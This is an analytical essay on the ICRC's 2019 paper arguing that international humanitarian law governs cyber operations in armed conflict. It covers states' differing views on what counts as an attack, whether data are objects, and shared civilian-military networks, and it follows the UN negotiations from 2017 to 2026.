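# The ICRC's position on humanitarian law in cyber operations and AI-enabled cyberwarfare

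## What the ICRC argued in 2019

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war, consists of the treaty and customary rules that limit how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whichever of them started it. Cyber operations are operations against a computer, network or connected device through a data stream. In November 2019 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in a nine-page position paper, *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations during Armed Conflicts*, that IHL already limits cyber operations in armed conflict, and that states still have to settle how several of the rules work when the target is digital.

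The ICRC describes itself in the International Review of the Red Cross (1997) as an independent humanitarian institution and a neutral intermediary in armed conflict. States have also given it the task of working for the understanding and faithful application of IHL and of preparing new law, which gives its legal opinions influence but does not make them binding. States make IHL by concluding treaties and by following general practices that they accept as law, known as custom. Paulina Rob, in Articles of War's *Revisiting Customary IHL Series* (2025), contrasts a treaty that states have agreed on with the ICRC's 2005 study of customary IHL, a codification by a non-state actor whose method has drawn criticism. The contrast has some bearing on the ICRC's 2019 paper, which cites that study, alongside treaty articles, for most of the rules it lists.

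The ICRC sent the paper to two groups that the UN General Assembly had asked to study how international law applies to states' use of information and communications technologies. The Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) was open to every UN member, while the Group of Governmental Experts (UN GGE) had experts from 25 states. Each met in New York that December.

IHL is separate from the law on resorting to force. The UN Charter forbids states from using force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Once fighting has begun, IHL puts the same duties on the aggressor and the defender. The ICRC insisted that applying IHL to cyber operations does not make cyberwar legitimate. The two bodies of law use confusingly similar terms. In IHL, an "attack" is an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. Under the Charter, the "armed attack" that triggers a state's right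 of self-defence covers only the gravest uses of force. A cyber operation can therefore be an attack under IHL without being an armed attack under the Charter.

The paper covers only armed conflict, and most of the disruptive cyber operations known in 2019 had taken place outside one. It is only partly settled whether a cyber operation can start an armed conflict by itself. *Cyber operations during armed conflict*, an ICRC commentary from March 2020, says it is generally accepted that IHL governs an operation with effects like those of a conventional strike, such as wrecked equipment or dead soldiers. It says state practice will have to show whether IHL also governs an operation that destroys nothing when no other fighting is under way.

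### Why existing law reaches new weapons

The ICRC's argument begins with Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that contains most of the written rules on attacks. Article 36 requires any state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances, a process known as legal review. The ICRC reasoned that states would not need to review future weapons under IHL if IHL did not apply to them. *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, which the ICRC published in 2006, tells reviewers to look first for a ban on the particular weapon and, if there is none, to assess the weapon and its expected use against the general rules. None of the specific bans it lists concerns software, so reviewers would assess a cyber tool against the general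 rules.

This inference is hard to fault as a reading of what the Protocol's drafters assumed, but it is weaker as evidence of what all states accept. Buchan (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that the Protocol has more than 170 parties, but fewer than 20 states are known to carry out reviews. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. Poor compliance does not undo the inference, though, because a state that fails to review a weapon has not claimed that the weapon is free of legal limits.

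The Protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". Buchan reports a widely accepted view that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, so software that merely stops a system working is a weapon for some states and perhaps not for others. The term "method" covers some of what this definition leaves out. Buchan counts distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails, as a method of warfare that needs review, but the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

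The ICRC cited the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, as judicial authority. In *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the ICJ held that the established rules covered nuclear weapons, even though most of those rules were older than the weapons and the treaty conferences of 1949 and 1974–1977 had not addressed them. The court reasoned that concluding otherwise would contradict the humanitarian character of the law of armed conflict, which applies "to all forms of warfare and to all kinds of weapons", including future ones.

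That reasoning does not depend on anything specific to nuclear weapons, so it carries over easily to malware. The states with the most to lose also agreed with it. Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all told the Court that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996* (1996), no state argued that new weapons are exempt from the rules because they are new. Judge Guillaume had doubts about applying traditional humanitarian law to nuclear weapons, but deferred to that consensus.

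The ICJ's 1996 opinion is advisory, so it binds no state, and the case did not concern computers. Its more serious limit is that finding IHL applicable settled little. By seven votes to seven, with the President's casting vote, the ICJ found that using nuclear weapons would generally be contrary to IHL, but it could not say whether their use would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges remarked that hardly anyone disputed that the rules applied, but that the conclusions to draw from this were controversial. The same is true of the cyber debate, where a state can accept everything the ICRC takes from the opinion and still deny that a given operation breaks the law.

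The ICRC invoked the Martens clause for cases that no existing rule covers. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, drafted the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899 to get past a deadlock over civilians who take up arms against an occupier. The modern version, in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I, protects civilians and combatants through principles derived from custom, humanity and public conscience in cases that treaties do not cover. The ICJ treated the clause as customary law and praised it as a way to keep up with military technology.

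*The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (Ticehurst, 1997) found that the clause had no accepted interpretation. On a narrow reading, it is a reminder that customary law still binds states after they sign a treaty. A wider reading is that conduct is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. The widest is that humanity and public conscience are themselves standards for judging conduct. In the nuclear weapons case, Russia called the clause redundant and the United Kingdom read it narrowly, while Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting, treated it as a norm in its own right. Rob notes that continuing disagreement apparently kept the clause out of the ICRC's 2005 study, and suggests that the ICRC's use of it in the cyber paper could imply one of the broader readings.

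The Martens Clause is the weakest support for the ICRC's argument, but the argument depends little on it. If the general rules already extend to new weapons, the clause matters only in cases those rules do not cover, such as an operation that does not count as an attack.

In its March 2020 commentary, the ICRC also argued that if IHL did not apply to cyber operations, a party that may not hit a hospital with a missile could lawfully destroy the same hospital's computers and machines with malware. This argument may persuade more readers than any of these citations. It works well where malware and a missile would have the same effect, but less well for operations that have no missile equivalent, such as quietly altering a tax register.

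Others at least share the ICRC's starting point, that IHL applies to cyber operations in armed conflict. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of armed conflict, judges in *Wired warfare 3.0* that IHL is generally adequate to regulate them. Ma Xinmin, then a senior official in China's foreign ministry, wrote in a personal capacity in 2017 that IHL should in principle apply to cyber attacks and that how to apply it remained open. *Twenty years on* (2020), which the ICRC lawyers Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann also wrote in a personal capacity, quotes him.

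### The three principles in a shared data centre

Most of the rules that protect civilians from hostilities apply only to attacks. A cyber operation is widely accepted to be an attack if its planners expect it to cause death, injury or physical damage. The ICRC also counts operations designed to disable a computer or network as attacks, though some states dispute this.

Suppose an army keeps its supply database on 20 of the 500 servers in a commercial data centre, and the other 480 serve civilian customers. The army's enemy plans a cyber operation to disable the database, and expects the operation to interrupt a hospital's booking system for six hours as well. Suppose also, as the ICRC would, that this operation counts as an attack.

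Distinction is the duty to direct operations only against military objectives and fighters, never against civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A database of an army's fuel and ammunition locations will usually meet both conditions, while an online shop's accounts on a neighbouring server will not. How far the military tenant changes the status of the shared building and cabling is disputed. The attackers therefore need a tool that they can direct at the 20 servers and whose effects they can limit as IHL requires. Without such a tool, the attack is indiscriminate and unlawful, for example if the code wipes every machine it can reach in the building.

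Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so a decision based on a sound estimate of a six-hour outage does not become unlawful if the outage lasts two days.

The harms in this comparison are civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and a six-hour outage of a booking system is not obviously any of these. But the ICRC also counts the foreseeable indirect effects of an attack. In its example, a cyber operation on an electricity network cuts the power to a hospital, and the resulting deaths of intensive-care patients count as harm from the attack. The planners in the data-centre case therefore have to find out what the hospital uses its booking system for. If it handles only routine appointments, they can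 expect some postponed check-ups, and the advantage of attacking a supply database in use during an offensive would very probably outweigh those. If staff also use it to assign emergency beds, a six-hour outage could cause deaths, and the advantage would have to be much greater.

The principle of precautions requires constant care to spare civilians and all feasible steps to avoid or reduce incidental harm. For example, the attackers might trace which customers depend on the 20 servers, choose an hour when the hospital takes few bookings, or lock the database rather than cut power to the building. An operation whose expected harm is not excessive passes the proportionality test, but it could still be unlawful if its planners skipped a feasible step like these.

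Hospitals have further protection. Parties to a conflict must respect and protect medical services, and according to the ICRC this duty applies to any type of harmful operation, even one that does not meet the definition of an attack. The duty also covers data belonging to medical units. An operation aimed at the booking system would breach it. The position is less clear when an interruption is only a side effect, because the ICRC did not say how much incidental disruption the duty allows.

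IHL gives similar special protection to objects indispensable to the survival of the population, such as drinking-water installations. Parties may not attack, destroy or remove them, or render them useless. The ban on rendering them useless matters most for cyber operations, because a cyber operation can shut down a waterworks through its control system without damaging the pumps.

States must also take all feasible precautions, starting in peacetime, to protect their own civilians against the effects of attacks. The ICRC's suggestions included separating military from civilian networks, taking the computer systems behind essential services off the internet, and working on ways to identify the networks that serve hospitals. In the example, the hospital would have faced no risk if the army had kept its supply database on its own servers. But because the duty covers only feasible precautions,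 renting space in a commercial data centre is not automatically a breach.

### Whether cyber tools can be aimed

All of this assumes that an attacker can confine a cyber tool to its target, which two attacks in 2017 gave reason to doubt. The ransomware WannaCry disrupted hospitals in several countries, and the data-wiping program NotPetya hit a very large number of businesses. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann put the cost of NotPetya at well above $1 billion, with some estimates as high as $10 billion.

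The ICRC answered that such tools do not spread by chance, because their makers have to build in the ability to self-propagate. It added that many publicly known cyber attacks had hit only specific objects. *Cyber operations and international humanitarian law* (2019), a shorter ICRC piece that accompanied the paper, was more guarded and said that self-spreading "usually" has to be designed in. That wording seems better, since the ICRC also admitted that little is known about the most sophisticated tools. The ICRC was not considering software that picks its own targets and methods, which AI has since made a practical question.

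Even in its weaker form, the claim has legal consequences. IHL does not ban cyber tools as a class, because they are not indiscriminate by nature, and a state that releases a self-spreading one will find it hard to argue that the spread was an accident. But the claim is only about where code spreads, and the harm can reach further. In the data-centre case, the tool could stay on the 20 servers and still take down the booking system if that system relied on something running there. An accurate operation can also be unlawful, as the ICRC itself pointed out, because malware can be aimed very precisely at a hospital.

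### Attribution and state responsibility

IHL covers only operations linked to an armed conflict, but attackers in cyberspace can hide or fake their identity. If a supply database goes down and nobody can tell whether the enemy or a gang of extortionists did it, it may be unclear whether IHL applied to the operation at all. The ICRC also worried that the taboo against such attacks would weaken if attackers thought they could easily deny responsibility.

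The ICRC replied that attribution is a problem for everyone except those who conduct, direct or control an operation, because they have all the facts they need to know which rules bind them. This is right about their duty to follow the rules, but it does little for a victim who wants someone held to account.

The ICRC said that the general law of state responsibility applies to cyber operations as it does to any others. Under that law, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces and intelligence services, and of private companies or persons it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for the conduct of militias or hackers who in fact act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. So if the enemy in the example hired a criminal group and told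 it to disable the database, the enemy state would be responsible for any violation the group committed in doing so. The ICRC did not say how much evidence a victim should have before accusing a state.

### The questions for states

The ICRC wanted states to reach a common understanding on three questions. The first was how military use affects the civilian status of shared networks and equipment. The second was whether an operation is an attack if it causes only a loss of functionality, meaning that a system stops working without physical damage. The third was whether civilian data are protected as civilian objects. The ICRC argued for protective answers to all three but acknowledged that the questions about attacks and data remained open. If disabling the supply database is not an attack, the proportionality rule does not apply to it, and only the special protection of medical services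 and the general duty of constant care cover the hospital's six hours.

The ICRC also asked states to decide whether existing law is adequate or needs adapting to cyberspace. It asked that any new rules build on and strengthen IHL, but it did not press for a new treaty. It thought the need for new rules would depend partly on how states interpret the existing ones.

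## Disabled systems, deleted data and shared networks

Most cyber operations in today's armed conflicts interrupt services, disable computers and networks, or damage or delete data, as the ICRC noted in its 2024 report on the challenges that contemporary conflicts pose for IHL. These operations cause no physical damage. How far IHL protects civilians from them depends on the answers to questions that the ICRC put to states in 2019, including what counts as an attack and what status data has. Most states have published no answer to either of these questions, and those that have published answers disagree.

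### Whether disabling a system is an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines an attack in terms of "violence". Sending code to a computer is not violent in itself, but an act can also be violent because of its effects, according to *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, an entry in an online reference work from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. Few dispute that physical damage is enough. The disagreement is about whether a machine that is intact but no longer works counts as damaged.

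The ICRC's main argument for counting the disabling of a system as harm came from the object and purpose of the rules, which treaty interpreters consider along with the ordinary meaning of the words. The rules on attacks exist to protect civilians from the effects of hostilities. If only physical harm counted, the most detailed of those rules might not apply to an operation meant to shut down a civilian electricity, banking or telephone network. The Protocol's wording also gives this reading some support. Article 52's definition of military objectives includes the phrase "destruction, capture or neutralization", and an attacker can neutralise a radar station without breaking it.

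Schondorf (2020), Israel's deputy attorney general for international law, took the opposing view in *Israel’s perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, arguing that the term "attack" in the law of armed conflict has always required physical damage. Some forms of electronic warfare, psychological warfare, economic sanctions, seizure of property and detention can do serious harm, but nobody has treated them as attacks. A different rule for cyber operations would have to come from states, and in Schondorf's view no such rule has evolved. Israel does count a loss of functionality that leads to physical harm. For example, cutting the power at a military airfield may be an attack if the planners expect an aircraft to crash as a result.

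This historical argument is strong and partly answers the point about neutralisation. Article 52 also lists capture, and if seizing property is not an attack, the list cannot show what counts as one. But some of the precedents are a poor match for disabling malware. A jammed radio works again when the jamming stops, whereas a power station that loses its control software may stay offline until engineers rebuild the software, much as it would if its control room had been bombed.

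Experts already disagreed about which cyber operations count as attacks when they wrote the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study, not endorsed by NATO or any state, of how international law applies to cyber operations. Rain Liivoja, a law professor, describes the range of views in the Lieber Institute's *CyCon Comes of (AI) Age* (2026). All the experts accepted that an operation is an attack if it can be expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. A majority also included operations that make it necessary to replace physical components. A minority thought an operation was an attack if it stopped the target from working. A still broader view, which several states have recently adopted, is that corrupting or destroying data can be an attack even if every system keeps running.

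States' views span the same range. *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (Biggio and Kastelic, 2026), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their published positions. It placed 12 on the broader side and six on the narrower side, and found no clear view in the other six.

France took the broader view in 2019, saying that an operation is an attack if its target no longer provides the service it was meant to provide, even temporarily. If the effects are temporary or reversible, the operation is an attack only if the adversary has to act to restore the system, for example by repairing equipment or reinstalling a network. France does not count flooding a propaganda site with traffic until it goes offline as an attack, and compares it to jamming a broadcast. Germany (2021) counts harmful effects on electronic systems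 or the information in them, but not mere intrusion or copying. Ireland (2023) adopted the ICRC's reasoning almost word for word. Biggio and Kastelic also place the positions that Colombia and Slovenia published in 2025 in this broader group.

Denmark's 2023 position is close to Israel's. It requires injury, death or physical damage, and it counts foreseeable secondary effects, such as deaths after an operation disables a military air traffic control system. The other four states on the narrower side, Australia, the Czech Republic, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, are harder to place because they mostly just compare a cyber operation's effects with those of a conventional attack. New Zealand refers to physical damage "including loss of functionality" equivalent to that from a kinetic attack. Biggio and Kastelic read this as narrow, while the CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states with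 a broader view. The number of states that firmly insist on physical damage may therefore be well below six.

The United States has avoided defining which cyber operations are attacks. In 2016 it advised states to consider, among other things, whether an operation's effects are kinetic or non-kinetic, and in 2021 it said only that cyber activities may be attacks "in certain circumstances". *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* (Bobenrieth and Watts, 2024) reports that under the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, operations with only reversible or temporary effects are not attacks, and that American forces may direct them at civilians or civilian objects if this is militarily necessary.

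Ukraine's defence ministry is developing an internal Green Paper under which a cyber operation counts as an attack if components have to be replaced. In the Lieber Institute's *Cyber Operations in the Multidomain Battlespace* (2026), Inna Zavorotko, who heads the ministry's international law division, calls this a middle position, although Liivoja attributes it to the Tallinn majority. Zavorotko applies the test to a December 2023 operation that cut off about 24 million subscribers of the mobile operator Kyivstar for two days and disabled bank terminals and air-raid alert relays, and concludes that it was plausibly an attack. But the harm Zavorotko describes is lost service and money, not broken hardware, so the ICRC's test supports that conclusion more easily than the ministry's does.

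According to the Lieber Institute's *The Law of Cyber Operations*, states did not converge on the issue in 2025 and will keep resisting wider protection for civilian data and networks because they value strategic cyber operations.

Whether disabling a system counts as damaging it also matters when an operation is clearly an attack, because the proportionality assessment includes damage to civilian objects. Suppose a party bombs a military power plant and expects the loss of electricity to disable a civilian telephone network for a week without physically damaging it. Those who don't consider a disabled system damaged have no reason to count the outage as incidental harm, unless people are likely to get hurt because they cannot call for help. The ICRC's reading counts the outage itself as incidental harm.

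In the data-centre example, the operation takes the army's supply database offline, along with the hospital's booking system for six hours, without breaking anything. On the ICRC's reading this is an attack, so the planners have to weigh the hospital's outage and take precautions to reduce it. On Israel's reading it is not an attack unless they expect physical harm, for instance because the hospital uses the system to assign emergency beds. It is not an attack under Ukraine's test either, since nobody has to replace a part, and probably not under the American manual, because the effect is temporary. On France's reading, it is an attack if the tool used forces the army's technicians to reinstall the database, but not if the database comes back by itself.

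An operation that falls short of an attack still has legal limits. Schondorf accepts that parties must consider the danger to civilians in all military operations and must respect medical units. The ICRC went further in 2024, arguing that directing disruptive operations at civilian objects, or ignoring their side effects on civilians, would breach the duty of constant care. But Bobenrieth and Watts report that some lawyers confine this duty to attacks, because it appears in an article headed "Precautions in attack". The American manual also cites an older rule that forbids destroying or seizing enemy property unless the necessities of war imperatively demand it. The manual does not explain when blocking access to data amounts to seizure. These limits alone would protect civilians much less than the rules on attacks do.

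### Whether data is an object

The rules on attacks protect civilian objects, but deleting a file may not damage any physical object. The ICRC argued that burning a tax office's paper files destroys civilian objects, and that moving those files to a server should not remove their protection. It also pointed out that deleting essential data, such as medical, social security, bank or election records, could harm civilians more than destroying physical objects would.

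Israel holds that "objects" in the law of armed conflict have always been tangible things, whether on land, at sea or in cyberspace. Biggio and Kastelic trace this view to the ICRC's own 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which describes an object as something visible and tangible. Bobenrieth and Watts report that most of the Tallinn experts thought data fell outside the plain meaning of "object". Schondorf presented Israel's view as the law "as it currently stands", which leaves room for states to change the law.

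The comparison with paper shows that the narrower reading has an odd result, but not that data are objects. IHL protected the paper itself, and the information only because it was on the paper. The argument may also protect too much. Every object that is not a military objective is a civilian object, however trivial, so if a patient's record is an object, a junk email presumably is too. The ICRC avoided this by referring to "essential civilian data", but the definition of a civilian object contains no such category. States could agree on one, though it would look more like a new rule than an interpretation of the existing one.

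By Biggio and Kastelic's count, only 11 states have expressed a view on whether data is an object under humanitarian law. Seven say it is, including Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, France and Germany. Israel and Denmark say it is not, and the other two want further study. If data is an object, deleting it damages an object and is therefore an attack, even if the hardware is unharmed.

Suppose the tool in the data-centre example deletes both the hospital's records and the army's database but leaves the servers working. If data are objects, a tool that cannot be limited to the army's database is indiscriminate, and planners using a more precise tool must still weigh the loss of any hospital records it would delete as a side effect. If data are not objects, the deletion matters under these rules only if the planners expect it to cause physical harm. They may well have to expect such harm when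 doctors can no longer look up a patient's allergies or medicines.

An operation aimed at the hospital's records would be unlawful on either reading, because the duty to respect and protect medical units covers their data. Israel accepts that this duty applies whether or not data counts as an object. The disagreement therefore matters less for the hospital than for the other tenants. If the tool wiped a pension fund's files instead, there would probably be no injuries and no special protection. On the narrower reading, almost the only limits would be the disputed duty of constant care and the rules on enemy property.

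Special protection does not cover all health data either. In the Lieber Institute article, Liivoja notes that not every medical professional or facility qualifies for it. The ICRC is leading work on a digital emblem, a counterpart of the red cross that medical units could use to mark their servers and other digital assets. The Tallinn centre tested one version in a 2025 exercise. An emblem would help attackers recognise systems that IHL already protects, but it would not extend that protection to other systems.

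### When a shared network becomes a target

Armies send much of their traffic through civilian cables, satellites and routers. The case for a less protective reading starts from the definition of a military objective, which sets no minimum share of military use. IHL also has no third category between civilian objects and military objectives. A cable that carries mostly private calls can therefore become a target because military orders also pass through it.

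American doctrine suggests how far reasoning from an object's use could extend. Bobenrieth and Watts describe a 2023 US Army publication that lists smartphones, the internet and social media as information platforms relevant to warfighting, and includes instructions to attack an enemy's data, information and networks. The publication is about how to fight and does not classify anything under IHL. It also uses "attack" loosely, to include mere disruption.

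The ICRC had already responded to such concerns. It argued that not every military use turns a civilian object into a military objective, and warned that a looser view could strip protection from much of cyberspace. The first point follows from the definition of a military objective, which requires that disabling the object offer a definite military advantage. Disabling a router offers no such advantage if the army's messages take another route.

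The proportionality assessment then depends largely on what counts as the object. In the example, the army uses 20 of the 500 servers. If each server is a separate object, the other 480 remain civilian, and any expected damage to them counts in the assessment. If the whole data centre is the object, the army's use of four per cent of the servers makes the entire building a military objective, and damage to the building no longer counts as civilian harm. Civilian deaths and injuries count either way. The servers are easier to separate than the power supply and cooling, which all 500 share.

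Biggio and Kastelic show that the status of data also matters here. If data are not objects, the possible targets are the servers, the computer systems and the building. If data are objects, the attackers can treat the army's files as the military objective and leave the rest alone. They may be required to target only the files, because Article 57 requires an attacker who can choose between objectives of similar military value to pick the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

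Hours before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a Russian operation against the satellite company Viasat hit a network that Ukrainian forces shared with tens of thousands of civilian customers. Zavorotko recounts in the Lieber Institute article that the malware erased modems and routers. Nearly 9,000 subscribers of one French provider lost internet access, and a German energy company lost remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Zavorotko considers the operation an indiscriminate attack. That conclusion makes most sense if each part of the network is assessed separately, because the Ukrainian army's use of some terminals did not make a French household's modem a military objective.

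In 2024 the ICRC gave armies more specific advice on how to avoid this situation. It said that states should physically or technically separate military from civilian infrastructure whenever feasible, and that an army able to choose between an ordinary commercial cloud, a separate segment of one and its own dedicated systems should not choose the ordinary cloud. The army in the example partly follows this advice, since its database is on identifiable servers. In many commercial clouds, software spreads customers' data over a changing set of machines, so an attacker could not target a fixed set of 20 servers.

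The ICRC's 2024 report was also firmer about the need for new rules. In 2019 the ICRC had said that they might be needed. The new report called interpretations that protect civilian objects only against physical damage "inadequate", and said that additional rules would have to be developed if states' interpretations left the new kinds of harm unaddressed. This is a sensible fallback, but it somewhat weakens the ICRC's legal argument, because it allows that the gap may lie in the law itself, not just in how some states read it.

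## What states have accepted at the United Nations

Only states can make the additional rules that the ICRC thinks may become necessary. Since 2017, they have spent much of their time at the United Nations on the more basic question of whether to declare jointly that IHL applies to cyber operations.

### The fear of legitimising cyberwar

By 2015, three UN Groups of Governmental Experts had agreed on reports about state behaviour in cyberspace. The third report listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, but did not name IHL, the law they come from. The next group tried to go further but ended in June 2017 without agreeing on a report. Cuba's representative, Miguel Rodríguez, told its final session that affirming that IHL applies would legitimise war and military action in cyberspace. Cuba also objected to equating malicious uses of information and communications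 technologies with armed attacks, which would let states claim a right to respond with force.

China and Russia raised related concerns at the first OEWG. In 2019 China asked states to be prudent in applying the law of armed conflict to cyber operations and never to recognise cyberwar as lawful. In 2020 Russia argued that IHL applies only in armed conflict and that ICTs do not currently meet the definition of a weapon. The ICRC agrees that IHL applies only in armed conflict. Whether ICTs are weapons matters little, because IHL limits how armies fight, whatever they fight with. For example, IHL forbids a soldier to flood a town by opening the gates of a dam, even though the soldier has not used a weapon in the ordinary sense.

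The ICRC answered the fear of legitimising cyberwar by arguing that limiting a form of warfare does not authorise it. It made this point in a statement to the first OEWG and proposed a new paragraph for the group's final report. It returned to the argument in July 2026 in *Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026), saying that nothing in IHL can be read as legitimising aggression. That wording comes from the preamble to Additional Protocol I. Cuba, China and Russia are all parties to the protocol, so they had already accepted, for warfare in general, that a state can affirm the limits on fighting without approving of the war.

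The ICRC's reply is very hard to rebut as a point of law. It also addresses Cuba's worry about self-defence, since a state can accept that IHL applies and still deny that a cyber operation is ever an armed attack under the UN Charter. But Cuba's objection was partly a prediction about politics. IHL permits some attacks and prohibits others, and a government with an agreed list of lawful cyber targets might find it easier to fund the units that attack them.

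In the UN's *Report of the Open-ended Working Group* (2021), states acknowledged that a number of them were developing information and communications technology (ICT) capabilities for military purposes. By the time the second Open-ended Working Group (2025) finished its work, they had also agreed that ICTs had already been used in conflicts in several regions. Avoiding mention of international humanitarian law (IHL) has not kept cyberspace peaceful, and its main effect now is to leave the limits on cyber operations vague. A state that wants to ban cyber weapons can still accept that IHL restrains their use until a ban exists.

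### Existing law or a new treaty

Some of the states that were wary of IHL also wanted a new treaty, but the two positions are separate. The chair of the first OEWG, the Swiss diplomat Jürg Lauber, summarised the treaty debate in an annex to its 2021 report. Some states thought existing law was sufficient when combined with the voluntary norms already agreed. Others wanted a legally binding framework because the threats were changing quickly and the risks were severe. Lauber also noted a suggestion that a treaty would make it easier to hold offenders to account.

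States were still divided in 2026. *From launch to delivery*, interface's analysis of the UN talks in 2026, describes a camp led by Russia and China that favours a state-centred idea of "international information security", and a Western camp that favours an open cyberspace under existing rules. According to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), the Russian delegation again pressed for legally binding agreements at a meeting in July 2026. South Korea said at the same meeting that existing law was sufficient and that states should clarify it instead of negotiating a new instrument.

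Many small states fit neither camp. In the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), a transcript of the July debate on international law, Kiribati said its position on a treaty was a matter of "sequence", not opposition. It had sent three people to New York, and the official who would draft its national position on international law also had many other duties. Kiribati had spent three years negotiating the UN convention against cybercrime, and said its networks were no better defended at the end. Malawi argued that the largest gap was between the law states had agreed on and their ability to implement it. Cameroon was open to new obligations, but only if states first found situations that existing law did not cover.

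A treaty could settle questions that interpretation has left open, such as whether data is an object, but states that cannot agree on what "attack" means now are unlikely to agree more easily on a binding definition. States that prefer to rely on existing law, for their part, disagree about what it requires. Israel told the July meeting that no new instrument was needed, but in the same statement it warned against assuming that rules developed for physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace, and said that data has no meaningful physical form. If states adopt no new rules and Israel's reading prevails, the rules on attacks will do little to protect civilian data.

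### The agreed texts from 2021 to 2025

The first OEWG worked by consensus. In the conclusions they adopted in March 2021, states reaffirmed that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies to ICTs, and that they needed to develop further common understandings of how it applies. The conclusions did not mention IHL, so the ICRC's proposal had failed. IHL appears only in Lauber's summary, a non-consensus document that he issued on his own responsibility. He recorded that IHL reduces harm in armed conflict and does not legitimise resort to armed conflict, and that some states wanted prudence in discussing whether IHL applied.

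A few weeks later, the sixth UN GGE agreed on the wording that states have relied on since. The group included experts from China, Russia and the United States, but not from Cuba. In paragraph 71(f) of their report, the experts noted that IHL "applies only in situations of armed conflict". They recalled the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, "where applicable", and saw a need for further study of "how and when" these apply to states' use of ICTs. They added that recalling the principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict".

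The experts used that last clause to put the ICRC's reply to Cuba into an agreed text, and the General Assembly endorsed their report by consensus. But they did not state directly in the paragraph that IHL applies to cyber operations during an armed conflict. Readers have to infer this from the first sentence, which is natural because a report on ICTs would have little reason to discuss IHL if IHL had no bearing on them. The words "where applicable" and "how and when" still give a reluctant state room to argue. The experts also left out the principle of precautions.

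Groups of like-minded states have been much more direct. The African Union, which has 55 members, affirmed in a common position in early 2024 that IHL applies to the use of ICTs in armed conflict. That March, Brazil and 12 other states from Europe, Asia, Africa and the Americas set out the rules at some length in *Application of international humanitarian law* (2024), a working paper for the second OEWG. The rules included precautions, the legal review of cyber tools and the use of legal advisers when armies evaluate particular operations. The states also said that planners must assess, as far as they can reasonably foresee, whether an operation's effects will spread beyond its target.

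These 13 states agreed that an operation expected to cause injury, death or physical damage is an attack "at the very least", but even they left loss of functionality and the protection of civilian data for further clarification. Differences within the group help to explain this, since Germany takes the broader view of what counts as an attack and the Czech Republic seems to take the narrower one.

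The ICRC had more success at the 34th International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which brings together states and national societies. In October 2024 the participants adopted, without a vote, a resolution that the ICRC had proposed. *Protecting civilians and other protected persons and objects* (2024) reiterates that the rules and principles of IHL "serve to protect" civilians in armed conflict, "including against the risks arising from ICT activities". It names precautions and the ban on indiscriminate attacks among those rules. It also calls on parties to conflicts to respect and protect medical services and humanitarian work with regard to ICT activities, and to protect infrastructure that serves several states, such as undersea cables.

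This is the clearest statement that states as a whole have made on the subject, and it goes well beyond paragraph 71(f). But the resolution is not a treaty, and most of its calls are for parties to meet obligations they already have. It does not define an attack or settle whether data is an object. In the preamble, the participants acknowledged a "diversity of views" on how the rules apply. A government can agree that IHL protects civilians from ICT risks and still hold that deleting a pension fund's files is not an attack.

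Gisel and Rodenhäuser, writing for the ICRC in February 2025, hoped that states would include language from the resolution in the second OEWG's final report that July. Rodenhäuser's *The ICT resolution of the 34th International Conference* reports that many states from every continent proposed doing so. The final report does not mention the resolution. In paragraph 40(b), states instead reproduced two passages from 2021, one for each camp: paragraph 71(f) in full, and a passage from the first OEWG's report that mentions the possibility of additional legally binding obligations.

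Elsewhere in the report, states noted that they had exchanged views on IHL, "without prejudice to their positions". Their list of topics for further discussion included sovereignty, state responsibility and human rights, but not IHL. States had already quoted the experts' paragraph in the OEWG's first annual progress report, which they adopted by consensus in 2022.

### The Global Mechanism and the Global IHL Initiative

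The Global Mechanism, a permanent forum open to all UN members, replaced the second OEWG. Its agenda includes how existing law applies and whether states should develop further binding obligations. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that at the forum's organisational session in March 2026, Russia, Iran, China, Belarus, Nicaragua and Cuba opposed the chair's way of appointing the leaders of its thematic groups. The dispute was about procedure, but the leaders will shape the groups' agendas and pass the groups' recommendations to the plenary.

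At the first substantive plenary, in July, Switzerland spoke for 33 states, including Brazil, Egypt, Ghana and Mexico. It said that applying IHL does not make armed conflict in cyberspace more likely and failing to apply it leaves civilians less protected. The group regretted that the 2025 report had not kept explicit language on IHL. The group must have meant new language, since states did reproduce paragraph 71(f). It asked the Mechanism to make IHL a priority and to work through realistic scenarios, such as operations against hospitals, water systems and energy networks.

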